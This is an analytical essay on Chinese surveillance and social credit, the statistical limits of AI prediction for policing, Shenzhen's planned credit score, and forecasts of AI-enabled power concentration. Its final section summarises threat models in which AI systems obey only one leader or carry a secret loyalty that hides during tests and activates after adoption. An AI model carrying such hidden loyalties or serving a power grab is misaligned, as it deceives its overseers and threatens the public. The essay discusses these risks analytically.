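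Something similar happened in Zhengzhou, which punished five people for the red codes but never explained how the depositors' details got from four banks to the officials.

Six cases can't show how common this is. Sania and colleagues also looked only for features that enable authoritarian practices and left the ones that restrain them for later work. That omission matters because fragmentation can both enable and restrain these practices. Poorly connected databases made social credit clumsy, and surveillance cameras can lose track of a person who crosses a county line. But gaps between databases offer little reassurance if a single office can already do serious harm with the data it has, as the one in Zhengzhou could.

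### Low-tech then, so low-tech now

In 2021, MERICS found social credit offices relying on spreadsheets, but the same government also had the health code. Judging what the Chinese state could do with technology by those spreadsheets would have been a mistake even before the recent progress in AI.

The health code had unusual advantages. Leaders needed it urgently, and it ran inside WeChat and Alipay, which people already used. It also seems to have been popular, scoring 8.49 out of 10 in a poll by the Party's own newspaper, the *People's Daily*. Social credit had no comparable emergency behind it and no agreed purpose. Its low-tech condition is therefore good evidence that connecting those databases was a low priority for the leadership, which makes it a poor guide to how a system the leadership badly wanted would turn out.

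Officials soon thought of other uses for the health code. Hangzhou planned to extend it into a personal health score out of 100, based on medical records and lifestyle data, according to the OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation. Zhang notes that technical rules in Zhejiang province also allowed the city's code to draw on a database of credit information and another of "key populations", a term the rules did not define. The score was only a plan, and the rules don't prove that anyone used the databases. But these ideas would have been much harder to pursue before the code existed.

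The findings about the IJOP are also getting old, since Human Rights Watch examined an app from 2017. The system's simple rules were already enough to help fill the camps, and Human Rights Watch expected even then that the authorities might come to collect more of the data automatically. Today's language models could probably also do much of the form-filling and sorting that exhausted officials at the time. We don't know whether the Xinjiang police use them this way, and so many records from the region have disappeared that the lack of evidence is not reassuring.

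### The costs of exaggeration and of complacency

Daum argues that exaggeration can make people complacent. Debates about technology often treat China as the extreme case, so if people imagine it as worse than it is, anything less invasive seems acceptable. People then worry about an all-seeing algorithm and pay less attention to the subtler, more comfortable control that companies and governments are developing at home. Daum also warned that the fuss over social credit could distract people from Xinjiang.

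Such a distraction matters because outside attention can have practical results. American companies had supplied much of the technology for Chinese police surveillance, and Kang found that this trade slowed considerably from 2019, after outrage and sanctions over Xinjiang. Campaigners could put pressure on the IJOP's suppliers, but they had no suppliers to target over the national citizen score because it didn't exist.

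The researchers who corrected the myth can reply that they never called the system benign. Brussee wrote that the absence of a score did not mean that social credit was benign or that China's wider surveillance was a myth. Daum wrote that Chinese police had sweeping powers with little outside restraint, and that reports from Xinjiang already confirmed fears about how the state would use new technology. Readers who became complacent had ignored what both had written.

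This is a good defence of the articles, but many people see only a headline. "China's social credit system is actually quite boring" and "China's Orwellian social credit score isn't real" are both fair titles, but either could give a hurried reader the wrong idea about Chinese surveillance. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens. It may be rarer than belief in the score, which still turns up in serious research. In their review of earlier work, Sania and colleagues list social credit in passing as an AI system for "behavioral scoring", seven years after researchers in Munich had searched China's provincial websites and found no such scores. The remark doesn't affect their findings, because social credit is not one of their six cases.

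A correction is most likely to make people complacent when it tells them only what does not exist. A correction saying that China had no national citizen score can add, in one sentence, that officials in Xinjiang were scoring Uyghurs out of 100 and sending many of them to camps, so that readers know where to direct their concern.

Systems in democracies need the same kind of specific scrutiny, whatever China is doing. Amsterdam's officials dropped SlimmeCheck after tests showed that it performed worse than the caseworkers' methods it was meant to improve on. They could not have learned this by comparing it with China's systems.

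## Do the limits of prediction protect people from AI surveillance?

Identifying future dissidents is harder than SlimmeCheck's task was. Dissidents are rare, they try to avoid notice, and many have not yet done anything to set them apart from their neighbours. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that no progress in AI will remove these difficulties, and that a perfect police state is therefore "mathematically out of reach". If they are right, people living under authoritarian governments have some protection that doesn't depend on their rulers' restraint.

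An inaccurate system can still be dangerous, because the police question or detain some of the innocent people it wrongly flags. Inaccuracy protects people only when the system misses the state's opponents, or when false alarms become a greater burden than the state will accept.

### Every threshold has a cost

A predictive system scores each person on how likely they are to cause trouble, and somebody has to decide how high a score must be before the police act. If the threshold is low enough to catch most opponents, the police will also catch a great many innocent people, and raising it to reduce those mistakes means missing more opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this "the autocrat's calibration dilemma". A better model eases the tradeoff, but both kinds of error disappear only if the model completely separates opponents from everyone else.

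Some operators do face this choice. According to an analysis of leaked files that Law cites, analysts who work with China's exported surveillance systems review the software's alerts and adjust its sensitivity. Anastasopoulos and Lian also point to a national registry where large Chinese platforms have had to file details of their recommendation algorithms since 2022. They see it as a record of a struggle over how much error the regime can tolerate. This interpretation stretches the evidence, because the filings they describe come from companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance and mostly concern what users see, not how the police choose suspects.

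They expect regimes to swing between too much repression and too little, which they call "threshold whiplash". Their main example is the end of China's zero-COVID policy. After local officials had enforced lockdowns for nearly three years, protests broke out in several cities in November 2022. Beijing lifted many of the restrictions on 7 December.

The example doesn't fit the theory very well. The protesters were angry about lockdowns, which confined people whether or not any software had flagged them. Beijing also loosened only the health rules. As Anastasopoulos and Lian note, the authorities went on detaining or pressuring people who had taken part in the protests, which doesn't suggest they had raised the threshold for political suspicion. The episode shows that a government can provoke a revolt by making life miserable for much of the population, but it is much weaker evidence about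 what happens when police software wrongly flags one person in a hundred.

### The arithmetic of rare events

The strongest part of the argument concerns the base rate, the share of a population that has the trait a system looks for. Suppose a city of one million people has 100 real opponents of the government, and the police have a test that is right 99 per cent of the time for both opponents and non-opponents. The test flags 99 of the 100 opponents, but it also flags 1 per cent of the other 999,900 people, which is 9,999. Only about 1 per cent of the 10,098 people flagged are opponents.

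In general, if *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of opponents whom the test flags and *f* the share of everyone else whom it flags, then:

share of flagged people who are opponents = (*b* × *s*) / (*b* × *s* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

Here *b* is 0.0001, *s* is 0.99 and *f* is 0.01. Anastasopoulos and Lian also give an example with only ten real threats in a million people. With the same test, about one in a thousand flagged people would be a real threat.

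Anastasopoulos and Lian write that processing power can't change this arithmetic. The formula stays the same, but *f* describes a particular test, and a better test may have a lower *f*. If the police wrongly flagged one innocent person in 10,000 instead of one in 100, they would have about 100 false alarms alongside their 99 opponents, and half the list would be right. They could get a similar result from a mediocre model by raising the threshold for flagging someone. If the higher threshold caught only 50 of the opponents but wrongly flagged only 100 other people, a third of the list would be right, and the police might not need the other 50 to break up an opposition group.

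How low *f* can go depends on whether opponents leave traces in their records that other people don't, which we can't determine from the mathematics.

### Checking twice

The police can also run a second test on everyone the first one flagged. If the second test is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent of the first's, the list shrinks sharply.

| Tests a person must fail | Opponents still on the list | Others still on the list | Share who are opponents |
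|---|---|---|---|
| One | 99 | 9,999 | About 1 per cent |
| Two | 98 | 100 | About half |
| Three | 97 | 1 | About 99 per cent |

With three such tests, the police would find nearly every opponent and bother about one innocent person in the whole city. That is close enough to a perfect police state to show that mathematics alone doesn't put one "out of reach."

In practice, though, two tests of the same person are seldom independent. A man whose mother is in hospital in Beijing might travel there every week, often at short notice, and stay in cheap hotels. Software that looks for petitioners in train records may flag him, and so may software that uses hotel registrations or station cameras, because all three record the same innocent trips.

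Even a modest overlap between the two tests' errors means that most people on the list are not opponents. If half of the people wrongly flagged by the first test are also flagged by the second for the same innocent reason, about 5,000 of them stay on the list, and only about 2 per cent of the people on it are opponents. If the overlap is a tenth, about 8 per cent are opponents.

Tests can also share errors if they were trained on the same records. Two models that learned to identify suspects from past arrests will both repeat the prejudices of the officers who made those arrests. Human review can also fail to be independent if the officer sees the computer's result before talking to the suspect, especially where superiors insist that computers cannot lie.

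Opponents can also exploit the tests' reliance on the same data. Someone who leaves their phone at home escapes every test that relies on phone data, no matter how many the police run.

But some police sources differ a good deal from one another. An informant in someone's apartment building and a record of their phone calls will often be wrong about different people. China has many of both, so a patient police force could probably do much better than 1 per cent, though still far worse than the table suggests.

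### When false alarms cost the state little

China's police could manage a list of 10,098 names for every million people. The country has 2 million uniformed officers, or roughly 1,400 per million people, so each would have to look into about seven people. Nationwide, the test would flag about 14 million people, only a little more than Pei's highest estimate of how many the authorities already watch closely.

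If the police ran the test once a year, they could easily handle seven names, but they could not handle seven new ones every morning. Anastasopoulos and Lian's point about slow human checks is therefore stronger for systems that produce alerts continuously.

The police can also rank the people on the list by score and start at the top, so the number of available officers sets the threshold. Suppose they have time to check 500 people, and those 500 include half of the city's 100 opponents. Nine out of ten visits would be to the wrong person, but the police would still find opponents a thousand times more often than by knocking on doors at random.

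Often the police don't need to predict anything. In 2019 the Moscow metro's surveillance system identified the activist Nikolay Glukhin, who had held a one-man demonstration. He had already protested, so the authorities only had to identify him. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in his favour in 2023, but by then Russia had stopped recognising the court. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is good at this kind of identification and at sorting leads for human review, but they claim it will do much worse at picking out future troublemakers among millions of people with no record.

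A police force can also avoid much of the base-rate problem by testing only people it already distrusts. Suppose 80 of the city's 100 opponents are among 2,000 people who have petitioned or protested before. If the police run the same 99 per cent test on those 2,000, it flags 79 opponents and 19 others, so four out of five flags are right. The police miss the 20 opponents with no record, but they may accept that if the experienced organisers are among the 80.

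Some governments are also fairly comfortable with false positives, and China's treatment of people in Xinjiang is the extreme case. In 2026 the political scientist Rory Truex interviewed Jennifer Pan, a leading scholar of Chinese censorship at Stanford University, for *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* Pan said that Chinese officials have incentives to tolerate many false positives to avoid any false negatives, even to the point of mass internment. Officials may lose a promotion if they let a protest happen, but probably won't if they harass a hundred harmless people.

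False positives become a problem for a government when they provoke a backlash, and Pan doubts that they usually will. She thinks the 2022 protests happened because the lockdowns had disrupted daily life for a large share of the population. She is not sure there will be much opposition if most people notice only less street crime and the police trouble only a small minority. Roberts added that more accurate surveillance might cause less backlash, which could make the system stronger. A better model would leave more innocent people alone, so fewer people would have a reason to object.

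A government's opponents may not be safe even when prediction fails. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe how Iran installed AI cameras to catch women breaking the hijab rules, and how women kept breaking them. In January 2026 millions of people protested in all 31 provinces, and the cameras didn't stop them. The limits of the technology gave people room to protest, but the government survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and the dead may number more than 30,000.

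### The authoritarian data problem

The argument so far rests on the assumption that the police have good data. Eddie Yang, a political scientist at Purdue University, argues in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* that repression makes the data worse, which Yang calls the authoritarian data problem.

A censorship model learns from examples of posts that are politically sensitive and posts that aren't. People who fear punishment either don't write the sensitive ones or disguise what they mean, so the training data contains plenty of bland posts and little open criticism. This may not matter much in ordinary times, when people go on writing bland posts. But in a crisis, many people suddenly say what they think, in words that were rare in the training data, and the model makes more mistakes when the government most needs it to work.

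Yang tested this with an experiment on Chinese censorship data. *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (Farrell, 2023) describes an early version, in which Yang scored 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese site similar to Twitter, with a real political sensitivity model from a Chinese social media company. The AI was less accurate where there had been more repression, and even less accurate during political crises. Yang then added more data. More posts from inside China made a negligible difference, but Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where people could write more freely, made the model significantly more accurate.

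Farrell gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so it is hard to judge how much they would hamper a censor. A model whose accuracy fell from 95 to 90 per cent in a crisis would still be very useful, while one that fell to 60 per cent would let through a lot of criticism.

It is also unclear how far foreign data can solve the problem. Law cites academic simulations in which added data did not make up for the bias in the original material. This is compatible with Yang's result, since the Twitter posts could have helped a good deal and still left a gap. Law attributes the problem to puns and coded phrases that people on Weibo use but Chinese speakers abroad often don't. He advises Chinese users of Western platforms to write as plainly as possible, so that censors can't collect more examples of coded language. But Yang's experiment suggests that plain criticism is also useful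 to censors, because they can't find it at home.

Separate evidence suggests that censorship affects what software learns. Yang and Roberts (2021), in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, compared word embeddings from Baidu Baike, a Chinese-language encyclopedia that operates under Chinese censorship, with those from the Chinese edition of Wikipedia, which China regularly blocks. Word embeddings represent words as numbers based on the words that appear near them. Words such as "democracy" and "freedom" had very different associations in the two sets, and the differences could carry over into other software that used the embeddings.

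Roberts told Truex that DeepSeek had refused to answer some of her questions about Chinese legal documents and had answered others incorrectly. Pan lost a conversation with it about tickets for the Great Wall because Mao Zedong had come up. A police force that relied on such a model to find political criticism might have the same trouble. But DeepSeek publishes its model weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Pan pointed out that anyone who has the weights can retrain a model to offset its political restrictions, so the police could too.

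*Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*, from IGCC, a research institute at the University of California, sets out Yang's argument and says that better algorithms, more computing power or more data would not be enough to solve the problem. Current language models may work better for censors than this suggests. They learn from text written in many countries, so their training already includes some of the foreign data that helped Yang's model. They can also often work out an unfamiliar joke from its context. A post unlike any before it could still confuse them, as could a blank protest sign like those of November 2022.

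The data problem is also much more serious for opinions than for movements. People can keep quiet about politics, but they can't easily hide their faces or stop taking trains. A facial recognition system learns to match faces from any large collection of photographs, whether or not the people in them are loyal. Yang's argument applies again when police try to predict who will become a dissident, because they have few confirmed cases to learn from, and those are mostly people they caught.

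### What facial recognition did to protest

Yang measured how well software classified posts. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) examined whether police purchases of facial recognition reduced unrest in China. Few studies of Chinese surveillance test its effects.

They took records of unrest from a database of news reports, which listed 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. They also searched almost 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found 28,023 in which police and other public security bodies bought from facial recognition companies. They then compared prefectures, the level of government between province and county, from one quarter to the next.

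Unrest led the police to buy more AI. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, or roughly 18 incidents, police purchases in the following quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations, or about 0.7 contracts. The average was 1.7 contracts per quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher before the unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to it.

Something else, such as a local economic boom, could have caused both the unrest and the purchases. Beraja and colleagues used the weather to address this problem. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, a thunderstorm can help determine whether people in a particular city also come out, but it gives the police no other obvious reason to buy software. When they counted only the unrest that the weather could explain, the effect on purchases was larger, at about 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

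Testing whether the purchases worked was harder, because the prefectures with the most AI often had the most unrest. A simple comparison could therefore make the technology appear to cause protests. Beraja and colleagues instead looked at what happened when the weather favoured unrest. In prefectures where the police had already bought a lot of facial recognition, such weather led to less unrest than elsewhere. An increase of one standard deviation in accumulated AI reduced the effect of the weather by about a quarter. Where the police had also bought many high-resolution cameras, the reduction was a half or more.

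AI bought by public bodies outside the security services, such as hospitals and schools, didn't reduce unrest, so the result for police AI doesn't just reflect well-run or technologically advanced local governments. Cameras without facial recognition didn't reduce unrest either. A year after buying AI, police forces hired fewer people, and more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol, so the police were evidently reorganising their work around the software.

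The evidence that AI reduced unrest is weaker than the evidence that unrest led to purchases. For facial recognition alone, only two of the four main estimates are statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Although the weather is close to random, the amount of AI a prefecture owned was not, so an unmeasured difference between prefectures could explain part of the result. The unrest figures also depend on what journalists reported. Beraja and colleagues say they don't think China owes its political stability mainly to AI.

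Even so, the study weakens the case that the limits of prediction protect people. Facial recognition mostly identifies people, so it could reduce protest without predicting anything. Police may have tracked down the organisers of one protest before they could start another, or people may have stayed at home because they expected the cameras to recognise them. The results don't show which happened, and that expectation would keep people at home even if the cameras were worse than they believed.

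The purchases also led to better technology. Within two years of winning their first police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, companies had produced about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of almost half. Many of these products were for commercial customers. So repression deprives censorship software of honest opinions to learn from, but it gives facial recognition companies money and possibly valuable police data.

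### What better models can change

Better models should reduce false alarms wherever the police already hold the information that would clear someone. A model that could read hospital records along with train tickets might work out why a man goes to Beijing every week. Language models can also help interpret coded speech and do much of the work of reviewing alerts. But a language model that uses the same file as the first test will repeat many of its errors, so although this second check takes little labor, it isn't independent.

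Many people decide to join a protest only when they see others in the street, so no model can find that decision in their records from the week before. This limits how well software can predict what individuals will do, but the police can still use it to find those who joined afterwards.

People also change their behaviour once they know what the police look for. Roberts described a cycle in which the government watches people, they find ways around it, and the government watches them more closely. Better models may let the police respond faster, but people can sometimes evade surveillance with little effort, or even without meaning to. Pan noticed on a visit to China that most women were wearing sun masks that covered nearly the whole face. She thought they wore them mostly out of vanity, but the masks also hid them from cameras.

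Officials will also keep distorting information. Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that local governments may hide trouble when their superiors want stability and invent it when they want vigilance. A language model that summarises false reports will produce a false summary. Roberts sees some room for improvement, because a government that collects information by machine depends less on people who have reasons to mislead it. Automated collection could work for cameras and phone records, but it does little for reports that officials still write.

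Pan and Roberts think it is too early to say who will gain most from AI. Pan says the models that help a government sort through information also produce much more of it, so the work could become easier or harder overall. AI may also let governments carry out mass surveillance they couldn't afford before, although whoever controls the models could cut those governments off. Roberts thinks people could use AI to search government documents for corruption, which once required the kind of organisation China has largely suppressed.

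That argument concerns the balance across a whole society, which may mean little to someone the police already know. The police don't need software to predict that the farming family in Jiangsu will try to take its petition to Beijing.

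## Could AI bring about the citizen score that never existed?

The police already know the farming family in Jiangsu, so a citizen score would matter more to the roughly 99 per cent of people on no watch list. The Chinese state has never had the staff or the records to judge them one by one, and language models make doing so much cheaper. Whether the state introduces a score depends largely on what the authorities now want from social credit, which they have spelled out fairly specifically since 2025.

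### Where social credit stands in late 2026

The main current text is *Opinions on Improving the Social Credit System*, which the general offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued in March 2025. The two offices want credit records for individuals in general, and faster work on records for certain professions, including lawyers, accountants, doctors, teachers and domestic workers. Cities and departments with the means may also evaluate individuals' credit. The offices mention using the results only as a reference when giving rewards, and they forbid evaluators to include private information or anything unrelated to credit. China's leaders have therefore approved local personal scores in writing, provided the scores work as incentives.

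To penalize people by blacklisting them, officials need a basis in a law, a regulation or a central policy document. Any measure that takes away people's rights or gives them new duties needs a basis in a law or regulation, though a local regulation is enough. The two offices tightened these requirements in the same document in which they widened the system's reach. They want new blacklists for the property market, the internet, the job market and long-term energy contracts, and closer credit supervision of live-streamers and people who publish their own content online.

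For companies, they called for an overall credit evaluation to determine how closely regulators supervise each firm. The State Council's General Office supplied the details a year later in its *Implementation Plan for Establishing a Comprehensive Evaluation System for Enterprise Credit Status* (2026). Under the plan, which has no grades for individuals, government agencies will normally grade firms from A to D at least once a year, using rules they have to publish. The NDRC runs the general evaluation, and ministries add grades for their own industries. Firms can appeal, and officials may not use the grades to keep firms out of a market or deny them public services they are legally entitled to. Ministries have until the end of 2026 to clean up company ratings that local governments introduced without following national rules.

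China still has no national social credit law. In 2023 the legislature put one in the second tier of its five-year plan, among bills to be submitted "when the conditions become ripe", according to a translation by NPC Observer (2023), a website that follows Chinese lawmaking. On 17 January 2026, the site's page on the *Social Credit System Development Law* still listed it as not yet enacted. The National People's Congress Standing Committee (2026) left the bill out of its work plan for the year, including the April revision, but listed AI legislation among the projects to prepare. The bill was also not among the ten that Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) described from the August session.

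Local governments are carrying on without it. In June 2026 the city of Chaoyang, in the north-eastern province of Liaoning, passed its own social credit regulation, which covers individuals as well as firms and defines credit as keeping one's legal and contractual obligations. This is close to the narrow definition Chinese legal scholars had argued for. Other local governments seem to be moving more slowly. In May 2026 the development commission of Yuzhong District, in Chongqing, was still forwarding the March 2025 opinions to its local offices.

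### Shenzhen's planned score

The closest thing to an AI citizen score in these official texts comes from Shenzhen, a technology centre of more than 17 million people. The city's market regulator has published a draft social credit plan for 2026 to 2030 that includes a "Pengcheng score", named after a nickname for the city. It wants to use big data and AI to build a "multidimensional" and constantly updated evaluation of residents' credit. A phone app would apply the score to renting a home, seeing a doctor, borrowing money and dealing with government offices. People with good scores might exchange points for benefits, submit fewer documents or have their applications handled first.

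So far this is only an announcement. The draft was out for public comment, and the regulator still had to design the indicators and the platform. The city aims for two areas of use in 2026 and ten by 2030, but the draft classes these goals as expectations rather than binding targets. The city also admits in the draft that the groundwork for personal credit is weak. The draft gives two different figures for how many personal credit reports the city expects people to look up by 2030, 200,000 in the main table and 1.8 million in the passage on the score.

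Brussee compares the personal scores that survived the earlier crackdown on city pilots to airline loyalty schemes, and says few people use them. The Pengcheng score may well turn out the same way. Other parts of the draft worry me more. The regulator wants AI to build credit profiles and identify abnormal behaviour. It wants to trace risk from companies to their owners, managers and key staff, using at least ten indicators. It also wants to explore using credit information in the neighbourhood grid system, so officials can deal with social risks before they cause trouble. The passage on the grid doesn't limit officials to giving rewards, and grid attendants already report on the people in their area.

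### A warning that reads like a report

In October 2026 Lin Jianxing, a doctoral candidate in law at Sichuan University, published an article on AI and social rating in the *Journal of Sichuan Normal University*. The Indian news agency IANS summarised the South China Morning Post's coverage of it in *AI could turn China's social rating system into surveillance tool, scholar warns* (2026). Lin thinks ratings can help governments assess risks and direct services to people who need them. But he warns that without strict data rules and strong oversight, detailed profiles built from people's digital traces could turn a tool for managing risk into one for monitoring behaviour.

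Some of the IANS story is easy to misread. It says in the present tense that rating systems convert citizens' online and offline activities into scores, which authorities use to predict what people will do. This may be Lin's general account of how such systems work, but readers who know the old story about social credit will probably take it as a description of China today. The headline encourages that reading by referring to "China's social rating system", as if there were only one. Readers learn only near the end that agencies and local governments run a variety of systems, and that only a limited number of cities rate residents' behaviour. Indus Age reposted the story for Indian readers in Australia the same day, under the title *AI could turn China's social rating system into surveillance tool, scholar warns*.

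The only working system that IANS names from the article is a platform in Anhui province that combines government data to find people on low incomes and improve welfare services. It could have other uses, but it is far from a score for everyone's conduct. The coverage is evidence that a Chinese legal scholar considers the danger serious and can say so in a university journal, but not that anyone has built the system he warns about.

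Lin also points out that a rating can influence how people are treated in healthcare, lending and government programmes even if it doesn't seem to affect anyone's legal rights. If a clinic sees high scorers first, everyone else waits longer. Residents of Shenzhen could therefore have good reason to worry about a low score even if the city truthfully says that it punishes nobody for one.

### What AI makes easier

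Messy records were one of the main practical obstacles to any broad score. Shenzhen's credit platform now holds 2.9 billion records from 68 sources, and the city's regulator reports that it corrected or standardised 10.8 million items of company data over five years. Language models are good at much of this work, such as matching files that probably concern the same person or extracting the relevant facts from a long court judgment.

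AI models also reduce the human labour that social credit relied on. Suppose a model could read one person's records and write a page about them for one yuan. Covering all 1.4 billion people would cost 1.4 billion yuan, about a tenth of the total ChinaFile traced to notices for the Sharp Eyes surveillance programme between 2016 and 2020. The Chinese state could still afford this if the real price were several times higher.

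Missing records are a harder problem. Even the model cities had almost no relevant records on most residents, so even perfect analysis of their files would reveal little about them. AI could create some of the missing data by analyzing video that nobody has time to watch. It could look for littering or jaywalking, for which Rongcheng once deducted points from residents. But officials would first have to decide that they wanted such records in a credit file, and then persuade the police or other camera owners to share the footage.

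### What AI leaves in place

The legal limits would have to change too. In April 2026 the NDRC and other departments reissued the national list of penalties and the catalogue of credit information, with the same number of entries in each, according to GMT8 Press' *Further clarify the scope of public credit information inclusion* (2026). Both are valid for two years, but the central authorities can rewrite them whenever they like, so they restrain cities much more than Beijing. They are therefore good evidence that the leadership doesn't currently want scores that punish people, but they wouldn't stop it from adopting such scores later.

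Objections inside China are a similar obstacle. Scholars and official media helped rein in the city pilots, but they were criticising local officials, and the central government came to agree with them. They would find it much harder to stop a project that had the top leaders' support. China has also joined a UN pledge against using AI for social scoring, as Brussee notes, but no outside body can enforce it.

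The most durable obstacle may be that the police can already target the state's opponents without scoring the general population, and AI makes that targeting easier too. HRIC reported in October 2026 that Anthropic, an American AI company, had disrupted a suspected intelligence operation that was based in China, aligned with its government and misusing the company's Claude models. HRIC linked the case to wider concerns about the use of AI to monitor politically "sensitive" people and communities.

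An emergency could change this quickly, as happened with the health code. Another epidemic, a war or widespread unrest could give the leadership a new reason to sort the whole population, and officials would now have much better software. Even then, they would be more likely to want to classify people for one purpose, such as permission to travel, than to judge each person's whole conduct.

### Would an all-purpose score tell officials anything?

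Brussee's more basic objection is that a score covering everything a person does would be too opaque to be of any practical use. His example is Alibaba, which had the highest possible credit score in its home province of Zhejiang despite its monopolistic behaviour and the government's crackdown on technology companies. An official checking whether Alibaba was a problem would have learned nothing from that score, or would have been misled by it.

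The example concerns a company, and the rating may have been accurate about what it measured. A firm can file its reports on time and still abuse its market power. But the example supports Brussee's general point, because a total doesn't show what went into it. Suppose two people have each lost 40 points, one for not paying a supplier and the other for petitioning in Beijing. A bank cares about the first and the police about the second, but the totals are identical. Adding more kinds of behaviour makes the total harder to interpret. The State Council seems to recognise this, since under its plan for companies, ministries will grade firms separately for their own industries.

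A single score can still be useful when it has a single purpose. In Xinjiang, officials used a crude 100-point scale to help decide whom to detain, and it didn't also have to measure creditworthiness. Brussee's argument against an all-purpose score is therefore strong, but it applies only weakly to a score that one agency designs for one decision.

It is also weaker against a written profile. A language model could report that someone owes a supplier 30,000 yuan, has petitioned twice and has a brother abroad. The bank and the police could each find what they needed, and an official could ask follow-up questions. The profile would keep the information that a total leaves out, so the Alibaba problem would largely disappear. Geedge's researchers explored something similar when they tried to profile people from intercepted data.

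Errors in profiles can be hard to notice, because a fluent paragraph based on two old records looks much like one based on two hundred. Profiles are also awkward for handling large numbers of people. A ticket system can check a list or a threshold, but it can't act on prose until someone turns it into a yes or a no. A model could do that too, by ranking people separately for each question an agency asks, such as who will repay a loan or who might join a protest. The state would then have many scores for different purposes and even less reason to combine them into one.

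An assessment written by a model could be worse for the people it describes than a citizen score. Someone who loses ten points for a listed offence can look up the rule and dispute the facts. They would find it much harder to dispute a paragraph that they have never seen and that the model may write differently next week.

Leaders might still want a general score to make people behave better, even if officials learned nothing from it. But people would have to care about their scores, and the residents of Rongcheng stopped caring once the points could only help them. People would care about a score with penalties, but the central government has ruled that out.

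### Five forecasts

AI has made a citizen score more feasible, but it hasn't given China's leaders much more reason to want one. I therefore think a national score remains very unlikely, but I expect AI profiles of particular people to spread. The percentages below are rough judgements as of December 2026.

| Question | What would count as yes | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Will China have a national citizen score by 31 December 2030? | The central government requires one score or grade for at least half of all adults, based on at least three unrelated kinds of conduct, with penalties for a low result. The proof is a published order, or documents that two independent organisations have authenticated. | 2% |
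| Will the national penalty list allow punishment for a low personal score by 31 December 2028? | The NDRC publishes a list that names a low score or grade as sufficient grounds for penalising an individual. | 3% |
| Will the legislature pass a national social credit law by 31 December 2028? | The National People's Congress or its Standing Committee announces that it has passed the law. | 10% |
| Will Shenzhen residents be using the Pengcheng score by 31 December 2027? | Residents can look up their own score and get a benefit from it in at least two areas, such as renting and healthcare. A journalist, researcher or user with no role in the scheme confirms this. | 60% |
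| Will there be good evidence by 31 December 2028 that Chinese police act on profiles written by language models? | A case file, court record or leaked document shows police in a named place questioning, visiting or restricting someone because of such a profile. Two independent organisations have authenticated it. | 40% |

The first estimate should rise sharply if Beijing gives a named agency a deadline and a budget for scoring individuals, or issues a single technical standard for personal scores in every province. A national emergency that brought back compulsory phone codes should raise it somewhat. Another city points scheme with discounts on bus fares, or another article about what AI could do, should hardly change it. The estimate should fall below 1 per cent if Beijing orders cities to close their remaining schemes.

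The current penalty list should expire around April 2028, which is a natural time to settle the second question. Before then, the best warning would be a city that punishes low scorers under a local regulation without objection from the NDRC. If the NDRC publicly overrules such a city, the estimate should go down.

If the legislature's work plan for 2027 lists the law for a first reading, that would justify raising the estimate for the law to perhaps 40 per cent. If the law is left out for another year, the estimate should be halved. Passing the law would not in itself make a citizen score more likely. It would make one less likely if lawmakers included the reward-only rule, because local officials would find that rule harder to ignore once it was law.

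Shenzhen's score has the best chance of launching because the city needs only a few willing partners and a phone app. The estimate of that chance should rise if the final plan keeps the target and a contract for the platform follows. It should fall if the final plan drops the score, or if no indicators have been published by the start of 2027. A launch alone would be little evidence of coercion. Establishing coercion would require evidence that residents had lost something they would otherwise have had, such as a school place or a licence.

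On the last question, I think police are more likely to use such profiles than outsiders are to be able to prove it. Tenders for software that writes reports on named people should raise the estimated likelihood of police use a little, and accounts from officers who had to act on those reports should raise it a lot. A vendor's demonstration should barely affect it. The estimate should fall if police forces that still publish detailed tenders keep buying search and transcription tools but nothing that writes profiles. A lack of information from Xinjiang shouldn't lower it.

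## What do the lessons imply for forecasts of AI-enabled power concentration?

Anyone can check at the end of 2027 whether people in Shenzhen are using the Pengcheng score. Forecasts of AI-enabled power concentration, in which a small group gains control of a state or society with few remaining checks, are much harder to test. They concern systems that nobody has built, many have no date, and if the worst came true, the people in control could stop anyone from reporting it. Outsiders who misdescribed social credit usually knew little about China, while some of these forecasters know AI very well but are guessing about governments.

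### What the forecasters fear

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues that autocracies are limited by their need for humans to carry out orders, since many humans will refuse to do some things. An autocracy with powerful enough AI would not have this limit. By powerful AI he means something like "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", and he describes four ways a government could use it. Swarms of armed drones could defeat foreign armies or follow every citizen. Surveillance systems could break into computers everywhere, read all electronic communication and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so. AI agents that had known their users for years could persuade them to be loyal, and AI strategists could advise the ruler on how to combine these tools.

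Amodei worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, followed by democracies with strong AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. He admits that the last is awkward for him to say as the head of an AI company. He mostly keeps his predictions separate from claims about the present. The total surveillance he fears would go beyond anything in China today, and he almost always describes it with "could" or "might". He is less careful when he writes that the Party "is believed to employ" propaganda through TikTok, because he doesn't say who believes it.

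*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar 2025), a report for the research group Forethought, applies a similar argument to democracies. People who try to seize power illegally have always needed help from soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse or reveal the plan. The report describes three ways AI could make that help unnecessary. A leader could replace staff with AI systems that obey only him. Someone could build a secret loyalty into a model, which would behave normally in tests and act on that loyalty after the armed forces had adopted it. Or a few people in a company or government could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to plan, hack and design weapons. The plotters wouldn't need a whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces didn't intervene.

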